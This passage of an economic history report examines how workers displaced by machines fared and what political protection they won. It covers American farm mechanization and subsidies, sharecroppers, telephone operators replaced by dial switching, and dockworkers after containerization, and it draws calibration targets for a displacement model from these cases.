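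*The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005), a USDA history, gives the workforce shares. *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* gives the number of farms, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Farm output* series gives yearly subsidies to farm operators, starting in 1929. The last column is subsidies divided by the number of farms, not adjusted for inflation.

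| Year | Workers in agriculture | Agriculture's share of GDP | Farms | Subsidies to operators | Subsidy per farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – | 5.7 million | – | – |
| 1930 | 21.5% | 7.7% | 6.3 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% | 5.9 million | $0.66 billion | $112 |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% | 2.9 million | $3.27 billion | $1,130 |
| 2000 | 1.9% | 0.7% (2002) | 2.1 million | $19.96 billion | $9,500 |

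### The share fell forty years before the numbers did

Agriculture's share of the workforce nearly halved between 1900 and 1930, while the number of farms rose. Olmstead and Rhode report in *Farms and Farm Structure* that the farm population grew from 22 million in 1880 to 32 million in 1910, then stayed between 30.5 and 32.5 million until 1940. Agriculture's share fell only because the rest of the economy was growing faster. A modeler who measures displacement by workforce share will therefore date it several decades too early.

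More than 15 million people moved out of the farm sector between 1945 and 1960, and about 16 million remained. By the end of the century, fewer than 5 million people lived on farms. The half-life of farming's share of the workforce was 32 years between 1900 and 1930, 12 or 13 years between 1945 and 1970, and 28 years after that.

The absolute numbers of workers are less certain. Percentages in Olmstead and Rhode's earlier article on the tractor imply that farm employment fell from 13.4 million in 1910 to 7.1 million in 1960. For 1910, *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White 2012) uses the population census count of 12.1 million. Monthly figures for 1959 in the Census of Agriculture range from 4.7 million in January to 7.2 million in June and average 5.8 million, almost a fifth below the 7.1 million implied for 1960. Farm work is so seasonal that the choice of survey week can change the count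 by more than several years of decline. An observation error of 10 to 20 percent seems about right for employment.

Family members made up 75 percent of farm employment in 1910 and still about 70 percent in the mid-1990s. The share of farm operators under 35 fell from 29 percent in 1910 to 8 percent in 1997. This suggests that on family farms, much of the decline came from young people not taking up farming, as in English bootmaking, and that fewer established farmers lost their places. Sharecroppers had much less control over when they left.

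### Whether farm incomes caught up

Official shares of output and employment give a rough measure of what farm workers produced compared with everyone else. In 1930 agriculture had 21.5 percent of workers and 7.7 percent of GDP, so output per farm worker, relative to output per worker elsewhere, was

$$\frac{7.7/21.5}{92.3/78.5} \approx 0.30.$$

The same calculation gives 0.38 for 1945, 0.56 for 1970 and 0.36 for the early 2000s. Farm output pays for land and machinery as well as labor, so these ratios are not relative wages. They also count a part-time farmer as a full worker. But Steckel and White report that the economist Theodore Schultz and others found the same gap in wages after accounting for differences in education.

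Dimitri and colleagues find that farm households once earned less than the national average but by 2002 earned nearly $8,000 more than it. Much of this income came from other jobs, and the share of farm households with off-farm income rose from 54 percent in 1970 to 93 percent in 2002. In 1988 almost half of all farms had sales under $10,000, and as a group they lost money on farming, while the largest 1.4 percent earned 43 percent of net farm income.

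Average farm household income also rose because poor people left farming. When a landlord replaced twenty sharecropping families with a tractor and a picking machine, average farm income in the county went up even if nobody who stayed earned more. A model fitted to farm household income will therefore capture very little of what happened to displaced people. The farm series leaves out their later earnings in Chicago or Detroit, which belong in the calculation.

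### How much work the tractor saved

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had saved the work of 1.72 million people, equal to 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

The first stage runs to 1944. USDA specialists estimated that tractors saved 940 million hours a year in the fields, compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million in caring for draft animals, for a total of 1.7 billion hours.

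The USDA made no comparable estimate for the later period, so Olmstead and Rhode constructed one. At the hours per acre of 1944, the main field crops of 1959 would have needed 3.67 billion more hours than farmers actually spent on them: 1.55 billion before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. The difficulty is that combines, corn pickers and cotton pickers arrived in the same years, and most of them depended on tractors for power. Olmstead and Rhode gave the tractor 75 percent of the saving before harvest and none of the saving during it. They then added the further fall in animal care, less the extra hours that farmers spent repairing tractors. This comes to about 1.74 billion hours. The total is

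$$\frac{1.70 + 1.74 \text{ billion hours}}{2{,}000 \text{ hours per worker}} = 1.72 \text{ million workers.}$$

Both assumptions are cautious. A more generous version credits the tractor with all the labor saved before harvest and a quarter of the labor saved during it, which raises the second stage to 2.65 billion hours. Farm workers also worked fewer than 2,000 hours in most years, typically 1,640 to 1,790. With the generous version and the shortest work year, the tractor saved the work of about 2.65 million people, or 42 percent of the decline. A fair range is therefore 27 to 42 percent.

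Even the upper figure leaves out some indirect effects, such as the labor saved by no longer growing feed for the horses that tractors replaced. Steckel and White include feed, and count combines and mechanical pickers as products of the tractor. They estimate that without this machinery the American economy of 1954 would have been 8 percent smaller. That estimate is for national output and can't be converted directly into jobs, but it suggests that 27 percent is somewhat low for farm machinery as a whole.

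### Pushed by machines or pulled by cities

The hours of labor that tractors saved don't measure how many workers they displaced. If one farmer buys a tractor and dismisses a hired man, and another buys one because his hired man has already left for a factory, both may save the same number of hours, but only the first tractor displaced a worker. The second case was common enough to matter for estimates of displacement. According to Olmstead and Rhode, USDA studies repeatedly found that farmers liked the tractor because it freed them from depending on hired help.

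The timing suggests that the availability of city jobs largely determined how fast people left farms. The number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to 920,000 in 1930, but the farm population hardly changed. Between 1931 and 1933, as city jobs disappeared in the Depression, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them. Mass migration off farms began only in the 1940s, once factories were hiring.

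But people were also pushed out of farming. Cropland no longer needed to feed horses lowered crop prices, and with them farm incomes, even on farms without a tractor. Farm wages stayed well below wages elsewhere for years after people started leaving in large numbers. Steckel and White attribute this to machines reducing the need for farm labor faster than people could move.

The decline can't be divided neatly into a share caused by mechanization and a share caused by city jobs, because the effect of each depended on the other. Mechanization lowered farm incomes but left people on the land when city jobs were scarce, as in the 1930s, and led them to leave in large numbers when jobs were available, as in the 1950s. A model should reproduce both decades with the same settings, which it can do only if the rate at which people leave farming depends on the work available elsewhere.

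### Public support for farm owners since 1933

Farm operators received no federal subsidies between 1929 and 1932. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the government began paying them to grow less, and by 1935 subsidies had reached $498 million, about $75 per farm. The payments were partly a response to need, since farm incomes were low even by the standards of the Depression and there were few other jobs nearby. Dimitri and colleagues add that the act played an important part in securing rural and southern support for the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's program of relief and reform.

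Subsidies fell to $200 million in 1955, probably not because farmers had lost political influence. Until the 1960s the government helped farmers mainly by keeping crop prices high, so consumers paid much of the cost at the grocery store. A 1965 law lowered the supported prices and relied more on direct payments, which moved the cost into the budget. Part of the growth in subsidies after 1965 therefore comes from this change in method. A modeler can get a consistent series by starting after that year or by adding the value of price supports to the earlier figures.

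The change of method can't explain the size of later subsidies. In 1996 Congress ended supply controls and replaced the older income support with payments not tied to current production. In 2000 subsidies were close to $20 billion. Government payments made up 46 percent of net farm income that year (Rosch 2020, *U.S. Farm Income Outlook*). After adjusting for a slightly less than tenfold rise in consumer prices, subsidies per farm rose about ninefold between 1945 and 2000, while agriculture's share of the workforce fell by 88 percent.

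Federal payments to farms have varied widely since. *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports from USDA figures that they peaked at $57.7 billion in 2020 and fell to $10.7 billion in 2024, in 2026 dollars. The December 2026 forecast for the current year is $43.6 billion, up 51 percent on 2025 after inflation, or an average of nearly $22,000 for each of the roughly 2 million farms. About $27 billion of that is supplemental and disaster aid. The regular crop programs are also growing because a July 2025 law extended them through 2031, and most of the resulting payments start in 2026, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

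These recent totals are uncertain. In November 2025, a policy brief by RaFF (2025) cited a USDA projection of $40.5 billion for that year, but the September 2026 edition of the USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Sector Income & Finances* implies that the total was $27.9 billion. Forecasts for 2026 rose from $47.4 billion in September to $55.4 billion in October, when *Government Payments Hit Record $55.4 Billion* (Rook, 2026) included expected aid for diesel costs. They then fell to the December figure. An error of 30 percent is a sensible allowance for any year that the USDA has not yet finalized.

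The average per farm also doesn't show how unevenly the money is distributed. Only about 44 percent of farms received any payment in 2006, and those that did received $12,687 on average, according to *Government Payments and the Farm Sector*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Farm Income Outlook* notes that most direct payments go to households with large farms, which on average earn more than the median American household. Hardship is therefore a poor explanation for these payments, though it may explain the subsidies of 1933.

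### Rural seats and the rulings of 1962–64

One obvious explanation is that farmers had more than their share of legislative seats. States often left district boundaries alone for decades while people moved to the cities. Tennessee had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a Tennessee case, the Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge such maps in federal court. In 1964, *Wesberry v. Sanders* required districts of roughly equal population for the US House of Representatives, and *Reynolds v. Sims* required them for both chambers of state legislatures. In *Wesberry*, a Georgia case, the Atlanta district had about three times as many people as the state's smallest district.

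There is no sign that federal farm support collapsed after rural areas lost their extra seats in the House, though it should have dropped if those seats had been the main source of farmers' influence. Subsidies to operators rose from $1.9 billion in 1964 to $3.3 billion in 1969. Sumner's *U.S. Department of Agriculture-outlays* shows that the USDA's total spending, which covers much besides farm support, fell by a quarter between 1964 and 1966 but was above its 1964 level by 1969. The 1965 change in farm policy makes this a poor test of how much the House seats mattered, and the rulings did not affect the US Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population.

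### Why a shrinking group can gain protection

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offers a different explanation. Everyone in a group benefits from a favorable law, including members who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Hardly anyone in a large group lobbies, but members of a small group each get a larger share of the benefit, so a few may find it worthwhile to lobby even if the rest do nothing.

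Two million farms are not a small group in this sense. Olson therefore explained large farm organizations by the services they offered members, such as insurance and cooperative buying, with lobbying as a by-product. Such organizations were common among American farmers, and farm cooperatives had 7.7 million memberships in 1956, with some farmers belonging to several. The small-group argument applies better to the growers of a single crop, or to the few very large farms that receive much of the money.

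As a group shrinks relative to the population, generous support for its members costs everyone else less, and people have less reason to oppose it. In 1935 there was one farm for every 19 Americans, so giving every farm one dollar would have cost each American about 5 cents. Today there is one farm for every 170 Americans, and the same payment would cost each of them about 0.6 cents.

The evidence across countries fits this. Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen reviewed half a century of farm policy in *Political Economy of Public Policies* (2013). Poor countries, where farmers are numerous, have tended to tax farming, while rich countries, where farmers are few, have tended to protect it. Countries have often moved from taxing to protecting as they grew richer. This pattern doesn't isolate the effect of farmers' numbers, because richer countries can also afford more subsidies, and their consumers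 mind high food prices less because they spend less of their income on food.

The handloom weavers became few and cheap to help, but Parliament gave them nothing, so shrinking is not enough to win a group aid. It seems to help groups that already have votes, organizations or allies in the legislature. A model could give group size two opposing effects, with fewer members meaning fewer votes but also less resistance to aid, and apply the second effect only to groups that start with a political voice.

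### How the sharecroppers lost their place

A sharecropper typically supplied labor, the landlord supplied land, tools and a mule, and they divided the crop. In 1930 there were 776,000 sharecroppers in the South, about half of them Black. By 1959 there were 121,000, which gives a half-life of about 11 years. The number of all other American farms fell over the same period with a half-life of nearly 60 years.

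The official statistics count each sharecropper's plot as a farm, so these plots make up more than a quarter of the 2.3 million farms recorded as lost between 1930 and 1960. Yet many of the sharecroppers had never controlled the land or decided what to plant.

Southern states had kept most Black citizens from voting since around 1900 through poll taxes, literacy tests, whites-only party primaries, and violence. Poll taxes also kept many poor whites from voting. When the federal government began paying cotton growers to reduce their acreage in 1933, landlords had the vote and powerful representatives in Congress, while most sharecroppers had neither.

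The cotton program's payments gave landlords two reasons to dismiss sharecroppers. Landlords needed fewer workers because they planted fewer acres, and they could keep all of the money if they replaced sharecroppers, who were supposed to receive part of it, with day laborers. The rules asked landlords to keep their tenants where possible, but local committees on which landowners were prominent were responsible for much of the enforcement. The payments also helped landlords buy tractors. The program therefore helped to displace sharecroppers while protecting landlords from low prices, and a model that treats farming as a single sector will include only the protection.

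Sharecropping began to decline before the mechanical cotton picker came into wide use, though many accounts blame the picker for ending it. The number of nonwhite tenant farmers, a group that includes sharecroppers, fell from 718,000 in 1920 to 521,000 in 1940. In 1945 the country had only 107 mechanical pickers, almost all on irrigated farms outside the traditional cotton South. It had roughly 4,000 by 1950 and 38,000 by 1961, and by 1970 machines picked virtually the whole crop. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the picker, together with falling cotton acreage, completed a change that tractors had begun in the 1930s.

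The mechanical cotton picker could also put Mississippi sharecroppers out of work where no local landlord had bought one. In an economic history of the tractor, White explains that the picker lost more of the crop in humid Mississippi and Alabama than in dry west Texas, so cotton growing moved west. Comparing counties with and without pickers would miss this effect, just as comparing states with and without tractors understates the fall in horse prices.

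### When the workers left first

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) describes a case in which workers left before farms mechanized, rather than after. The Mississippi River flood of 1927 drove many Black families from their homes, and many never returned. Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry. The flooded counties lost Black population immediately and did not regain it, and over the following decades their landowners mechanized much more than those in the dry counties.

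The flood might also have encouraged mechanization by damaging land or destroying buildings and animals, and careful comparison can only partly rule this out. But the result fits the pattern in the earlier cases, where cheap labor delayed mechanization. Planters profited from a large supply of cheap labor, so they tried to prevent Black workers from leaving, and local authorities supported them. The workers' lack of political power may therefore have postponed their displacement by keeping them in badly paid work that a machine could have done. A model in which weak groups always lose their jobs sooner would not capture this effect.

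It also suggests that machines pushed out fewer workers in the counties where labor left early. A modeler who attributes every departure from those counties to tractors would miss that the departures also contributed to the spread of tractors.

### Voice gained by moving north

More than 4 million Black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970. Not all had been sharecroppers, and many left to escape segregation and violence as much as low pay. They could generally vote in the North and West.

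*Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* (Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini, 2023) examined whether the arrival of Black southerners changed politics in northern counties. Migrants might have chosen places that were already becoming more liberal, so the study predicted each county's arrivals from where earlier migrants from each southern state had settled. Counties with larger predicted arrivals became more Democratic and saw more civil rights activism. Black voters were only part of the reason, because support also grew among some white residents, especially progressive and working-class ones. One possible reason is that local newspapers reported more on lynchings in the South.

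The method works only if earlier migrants did not settle in places that would have turned toward civil rights anyway. If that assumption holds, displacement and political voice were connected in a way that the simple loop doesn't allow. People lost their work, moved, gained the vote, and helped build support for the laws that later enfranchised those who had stayed. The effect of displacement on political voice is then positive, with a lag of decades.

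Widespread Black voter registration came too late to help sharecroppers as an occupation. By 1959, 84 percent of the sharecropping places that existed in 1930 had gone. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 percent of eligible Black residents were registered to vote shortly before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and almost 60 percent were two years later.

### Two targets, one firmer than the other

Farm owners provide the firmer target. From 1945 to 2000, agriculture's share of the workforce fell by nearly nine-tenths, while total real subsidies roughly tripled. The size of the increase depends on the end date, because payments in 2012 were less than half those of 2000 even before adjusting for inflation, but real subsidies were not clearly below their 1945 level in either year. A model should therefore be rejected if it makes support for an enfranchised group fall roughly in proportion to the group's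 economic share. The target measures only one kind of influence, public money received, and that money went to those who stayed in farming, so it reveals little about the influence of farmers' children who left.

The second target is the difference in outcomes between groups with and without political voice. Sharecropper farms disappeared about five times as fast as other farms, and federal money went mainly to the sharecroppers' landlords. But owners had land as well as votes, and no landlord could evict them, so some of the gap would have existed even if every sharecropper had voted.

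Black farmers who were not sharecroppers offer a partial check. In 1959 the South had 272,000 nonwhite farm operators. Even if all 121,000 remaining sharecroppers were Black, at least 151,000 of them owned land or rented it on better terms than sharecroppers did. By 1974 fewer than 48,000 nonwhite operators of any kind were left, so at least two-thirds of this better-placed group had gone within fifteen years. The total number of American farms fell by a little over a quarter in the 1960s. Land alone evidently gave these farmers much less security than it gave others. But many of their farms were small, small farms were vanishing everywhere, and Black southerners were gaining the vote for most of those years. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of political voice from the effects of farm size and discrimination in lending. A modeler should require a model to reproduce the direction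 of the gap between owners and sharecroppers, but allow a wide tolerance on its size.

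## Telephone operators in the United States, 1920–1940

Many American telephone operators lost their jobs overnight when the telephone company in their city switched to dial telephones. Cities switched in different years, and census records show what thousands of the operators were doing up to ten years later. Using these records, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found lasting harm to incumbent operators but little or none to the younger women who would otherwise have followed them into the job.

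### Who worked the switchboards

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, where an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a jack. The operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers, because each new subscriber could call all the existing ones. By the early 1920s AT&T, which dominated the industry, was the largest employer in the country, and about half of its workers were operators.

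Most operators were young, white, American-born women, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Internal company memos put turnover at up to 40 percent a year, so many women worked as operators at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate the share at about 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900.

The table uses their census counts for the telephone industry. The middle columns apply their percentages to the totals.

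| Year | All operators | White, American-born women aged 16–25 | Everyone else | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 21,000 | 8% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 42,000 | 12% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 74,000 | 23% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 110,000 | 40% |

The total number of operators was higher in 1940 than in 1920, even though 60 percent of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials by 1940. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an engineering history page, puts the peak in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000 operators at AT&T alone. A modeler looking only at the national headcount would hardly notice the automation, but the number of young operators fell 61 percent in the 1930s, while the number of other operators rose by almost half. Dial equipment handled only local calls at first, and the remaining long-distance and information calls needed more experienced staff.

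### Different cities, different dates

AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917. Each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they completed the connection. A company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, but the cutover, when technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment, took only minutes.

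In separate work on AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross found that mechanical switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and that the company had to reorganize much of its business around the new equipment. Its last manual exchanges closed in 1978. Displacement was therefore sudden in each city but slow across the country, and a model that tracks only national averages can't show the sudden local losses.

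AT&T's local telephone companies made their own decisions about when to switch to dial, so similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample is limited to cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. Of these 2,845 cities, 261 had switched by 1940. The study compares changes in each city that switched with changes over the same years in cities that had not.

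After a city's cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. Nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city disappeared.

The main threat to this method is that companies may have automated where workers were scarce, since displaced women would easily have found other work there. The evidence is mostly against this. City size explained far more about which cities switched than any other factor, and young women's employment had been moving similarly in both groups of cities. Adjusting for expected local job growth didn't change the results. The cause is clearer than in any other episode so far, because one machine took over one task on a known date in each city.

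### What happened to the women who held the jobs

Women usually changed their names when they married, so historians have rarely been able to follow them from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census records to their relatives' family trees. They traced 27,473 operators over ten years, about one in six of those they looked for, and weighted the sample to correct for the kinds of women it missed. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and family background in her neighborhood.

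The table gives the effect of a cutover on incumbents at the next census, in percentage points. The standard errors, in parentheses, are the typical size of the estimation error.

| Age before the cutover | Still a telephone operator | Working at all | In a lower-paid occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | −8.7 (1.3) | −4.2 (1.2) | +10.5 (1.8) |
| 16–20 | −5.0 (1.2) | −4.1 (2.0) | +7.4 (2.4) |
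| 21–25 | −7.4 (1.7) | −2.6 (1.7) | +12.5 (2.9) |
| 26 and over | −13.9 (2.1) | −6.6 (2.1) | +9.0 (2.9) |

The effect in the first column looks small because only about a quarter of operators would still have been in the job ten years later without a cutover. The machine, which removed most of the local jobs, cut that share by roughly a third. Women over 25 lost the most because they were the most likely to have made a career of the job. In a stricter comparison between each operator and her own matched neighbors, employment falls slightly more for this older group, but the effect on their pay becomes too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

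Very few of the displaced women took other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards in hotels and offices. Some, especially the older ones, moved away. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 or 6 percent less than the ones they would have held without the cutover. In cities that kept manual service, former operators worked in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than those of similar women, so the cutover eliminated most of that advantage.

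These figures probably understate the initial harm, because a woman who lost her job in 1921 had nine years to recover before the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators. A year later, 51 had work, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and then earned less. The pay estimates also miss any pay cut within an occupation. The census did not record wages until 1940, so the study assigns every woman her occupation's typical pay in that year.

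### What happened to the women who came after

To study women entering the workforce, Feigenbaum and Gross compared women aged 16 to 25 in each census with women of the same age in earlier ones. A cutover reduced the share of young, white, American-born women who worked as operators by 0.66 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on the share who worked at all (+0.03 points), school attendance or marriage rates.

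The employment estimate for entrants has a standard error of 0.43 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval just includes a loss as large as the whole shock. Among incumbents, employment fell by about half a job for every operator job lost to the cutover (4.2 divided by 8.7). The same ratio for entrants is about zero, but with a standard error of two-thirds of a job. The employment estimates alone therefore suggest a difference between the two groups but don't prove it.

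The evidence on which jobs young women took is stronger. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.52. If the would-be operators had stopped working instead, the restaurant share would have risen by only 0.06 points and the secretarial share by only 0.18 (they would still have risen because the shares must add up to 100 percent).

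Women aged 21 to 25 moved into office and restaurant jobs in similar numbers, while those aged 16 to 20 went mainly into restaurants, where pay was lower. The typical pay of young women's occupations fell by about 1 percent overall and 2 percent for the younger group. These figures are averages over all working women, fewer than 2 percent of whom had lost a place as an operator, so the loss could have been large for each of those few if it fell mainly on them. "Little or no harm to entrants" is therefore a fair description of their employment but is less certain for their pay.

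### Why other employers took them in

Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign in the 1940 census that falling wages had led employers to hire more women, but their data can't rule out a wage change of 10 percent in either direction. Young white women also didn't take a larger share of these jobs from other groups. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the hiring, since companies usually raised their rates after a cutover, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

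Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had struggled to compete with the telephone company for staff could now hire a stenographer to take notes. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that automation encourages firms to create new tasks for people. The growth in restaurant work shows no such pattern, so new tasks are at best part of the explanation.

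The recovery also depended on conditions that a modeler can't assume will hold elsewhere. Office work was expanding, and white-collar jobs grew from about 20 percent of women's nonfarm employment in 1900 to nearly 50 percent in 1950. Young women's employment fell after a cutover in cities where the Depression hit hardest. Displacement also seems to have outweighed new hiring in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. Only about 2 percent of young women's jobs disappeared. If machines had taken over office and restaurant work at the same time, young women would have had far fewer other jobs to take.

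### Strikes before the dial

Operators briefly had considerable bargaining power. In April 1919, when the federal government still controlled the telephone system after the war, a strike stopped service across New England. The Electrical Worker's *Boston History Trail Honors IBEW Sister Julia O'Connor* (2025), a union account, reports that 8,000 operators struck for five days and won a raise of $3 to $4 a week and the right to bargain collectively. When and Where in Boston's *New England Telephone Operators' Union Strike begins* reports about 12,000 strikers, two-thirds of them women, or about 8,000 women, which matches the union account's number of operators.

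The women won this more than a year before the Nineteenth Amendment guaranteed American women the vote, but they had political allies. Mass Moments' *April 20, 1919* reports that pressure from the press and Massachusetts politicians led the postmaster general to allow direct negotiations. According to WGBH's *The More Things Change* (2016), many strikers also had Irish fathers and brothers who were gaining influence in unions and elections.

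The operators' bargaining power didn't last, and a second New England strike failed in 1923. *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923), a sympathetic report written during the strike, accused the company of trying to crush it and of favoring an employer-controlled "company union". Company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions by the mid-1920s, before most cities switched to dial. High turnover had weakened organizing from the start, and *The Electrical Worker* gives it as one reason an early local in Cleveland folded.

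Mass Moments says that the 1919 strike persuaded the company to reduce its dependence on operators. The strike can't have started the change, because the engineers' recommendation came two years earlier, but labor trouble may have influenced where the change happened. Among cities of similar size, those with an operators' union by 1920 were almost 9 percentage points more likely to switch by 1940, though a past strike made no clear difference. None of these sources measures whether displaced operators gained or lost political influence, so the episode can't be used to estimate how income affects it.

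### What a model has to reproduce

The target has three parts, and a model should match all of them with the same settings:

1. The number of young operators in a city falls by 50 to 80 percent as soon as the machine arrives, and stays down.
2. At the next census, incumbents are about 4 points less likely to be working, or 7 points if they were over 25. Those who do work are about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.
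3. Entrants' overall employment changes by about zero, with a standard error of 0.43 points, as they move into restaurant and office work.

Models that treat all workers in an occupation as alike fail this test. If every operator had the same 40 percent chance of leaving each year, only 0.6 percent would remain after ten years (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006), but about a quarter did in cities without a cutover. A lower common rate could match that average but couldn't explain why the cutover eliminated nearly three times as many jobs for women over 25 as for women under 21. A model needs at least two kinds of worker, those who stay briefly and those who make the job a career.

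Models in which every displacement becomes a permanent loss of employment also fail, though not on the most obvious figure. Such a model predicts that entrants' employment falls by 0.66 points and that the restaurant share rises by only 0.06. With no allowance for model error, the implausibilities are

$$\frac{0.03+0.66}{0.43} \approx 1.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.81-0.06}{0.20} \approx 3.7.$$

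The model is consistent with the employment figure, but the growth in restaurant work rules it out. Allowing for a model error of more than about 0.15 points on the restaurant share would make the model consistent with that growth, but it would still have to be reconciled with the government survey, in which 51 of the 78 women had work within a year.

Displaced workers do not always move smoothly into other work. The handloom weavers stayed in their trade for decades after their pay collapsed, but operators did not have that choice when an exchange cut over to dial service. Because the census was taken only every ten years, the episode can be used to test predictions of where workers ended up, but not of how many months they spent without work.

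## Dockworkers and the shipping container since 1955

Until the 1950s dockworkers (longshoremen in America, dockers in Britain) loaded ships largely by hand, moving sacks, crates and barrels a few at a time. In 1956 the American trucking owner Malcom McLean began shipping cargo in truck-sized steel boxes, and within about twenty years cranes were lifting most suitable cargo in these containers. The number of dockworkers collapsed, as the number of handloom weavers had, but in American ports the pay of those who remained rose. Unlike farm owners, who had won their protection through politics, dockworkers won much of theirs because they could close a port, which they could still do after containers arrived.

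### How the container saved labor

On the US West Coast in 1960, handling loose cargo took a gang of at least nine men aboard ship, plus four more for loading by hand, and others on the dock. A crane moves a container in a single lift, often after workers elsewhere have packed it. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, in their study of containers and world trade, report that dock labor handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons in 1970. At the 1970 rate, the same tonnage would need 94 percent fewer dockworkers. The labor saving across the whole economy was smaller because containers also had to be packed, but much of that work had moved away from the docks.

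Container ships reached Britain in 1966. Ten years later, containers carried 80 percent of the British trade suited to them, according to *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017).

The British figures below are counts of registered dockworkers from Hansard (1976), Hansard (1988) and Hansard (1989), taken at the end of the year except in 1989. The New York figures cover longshoremen and cargo checkers and come from reports by the port's regulator, including the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report, 1962-1963* (1963).

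| Year | Britain | New York | Average yearly earnings, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 73,690 | – | $2,356 |
| 1955 | 77,743 | – | – |
| 1962 | 64,717 | 27,000 | $5,364 |
| 1963–64 | 63,255 | 24,605 | $5,236 |
| 1970 | 44,588 | – | – |
| 1975 | 31,835 | – | – |
| 1979 | 25,770 | 11,065 | $24,029 |
| 1987 | 9,945 | – | – |
| May 1989 | 9,280 | – | – |

The British register of dockworkers shrank by 85 percent between the end of 1965 and May 1989, with a half-life of about eight years. It had already shrunk by 18 percent in the ten years before container ships arrived, so containers can't explain the whole decline. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor had removed about 18,000 mostly casual workers from the port before containers mattered much. A modeler should therefore start the New York series in the early 1960s.

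Hansard (1984) gives yearly averages for British dockworkers from the same dock labor board as the year-end counts. Most are within 6 percent of what the year-end counts imply, but the averages for 1971 and 1972 are about 13 percent higher. An observation error of 5 percent seems fair for most years, with a larger error for 1971 and 1972.

### What West Coast employers bought in 1960

The West Coast longshoremen's union, led by Harry Bridges, had protected jobs through work rules. The rules limited the weight of each load, required longshoremen to handle some cargo twice, and set the size of gangs. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) records how the union sold these rules to the employers:

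1. The employers paid $1.5 million they had already set aside and $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $29 million in all.
2. The union gave up multiple handling, the load limits wherever methods had changed, and any rule that required employers to hire unnecessary men. It kept safety rules and a ban on "speed-up", meaning an onerous workload for an individual.
3. The money guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if trade fell. It also paid for other benefits, including early retirement.
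4. The men had to keep working during most disputes. If they stopped, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly the fund's entire daily income.

Only men who were already fully registered, known as "A" men, qualified for the agreement's new benefits. The encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* describes a second class of "B" men, who could not claim these benefits and got work when the list of "A" men ran out.

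FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, so the longshoremen's $29 million was about a seventh of the savings. According to the same account, the union's leaders thought they could not hold off new technology forever. The union had bargaining power, but it was isolated from the wider labor movement, and the government ignored or harassed it.

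### New York's royalty and guaranteed income

On the East Coast, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), won a royalty on containers that outsiders had packed or unpacked. An arbitration award of November 1960 set rates from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 a ton on ships largely fitted for containers. The award, reprinted in the *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) of port employers, let the union seek a higher rate from October 1961 if containers were eliminating substantially more work, and let employers seek a lower one if they were not. New York's longshoremen thus obtained, without legislation, something close to the machine tax that the English spinners' defenders had wanted in 1780.

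In the mid-1960s, employers guaranteed New York's longshoremen pay for 1,600 hours a year in return for smaller work gangs. They later raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, a full year at 40 hours a week.

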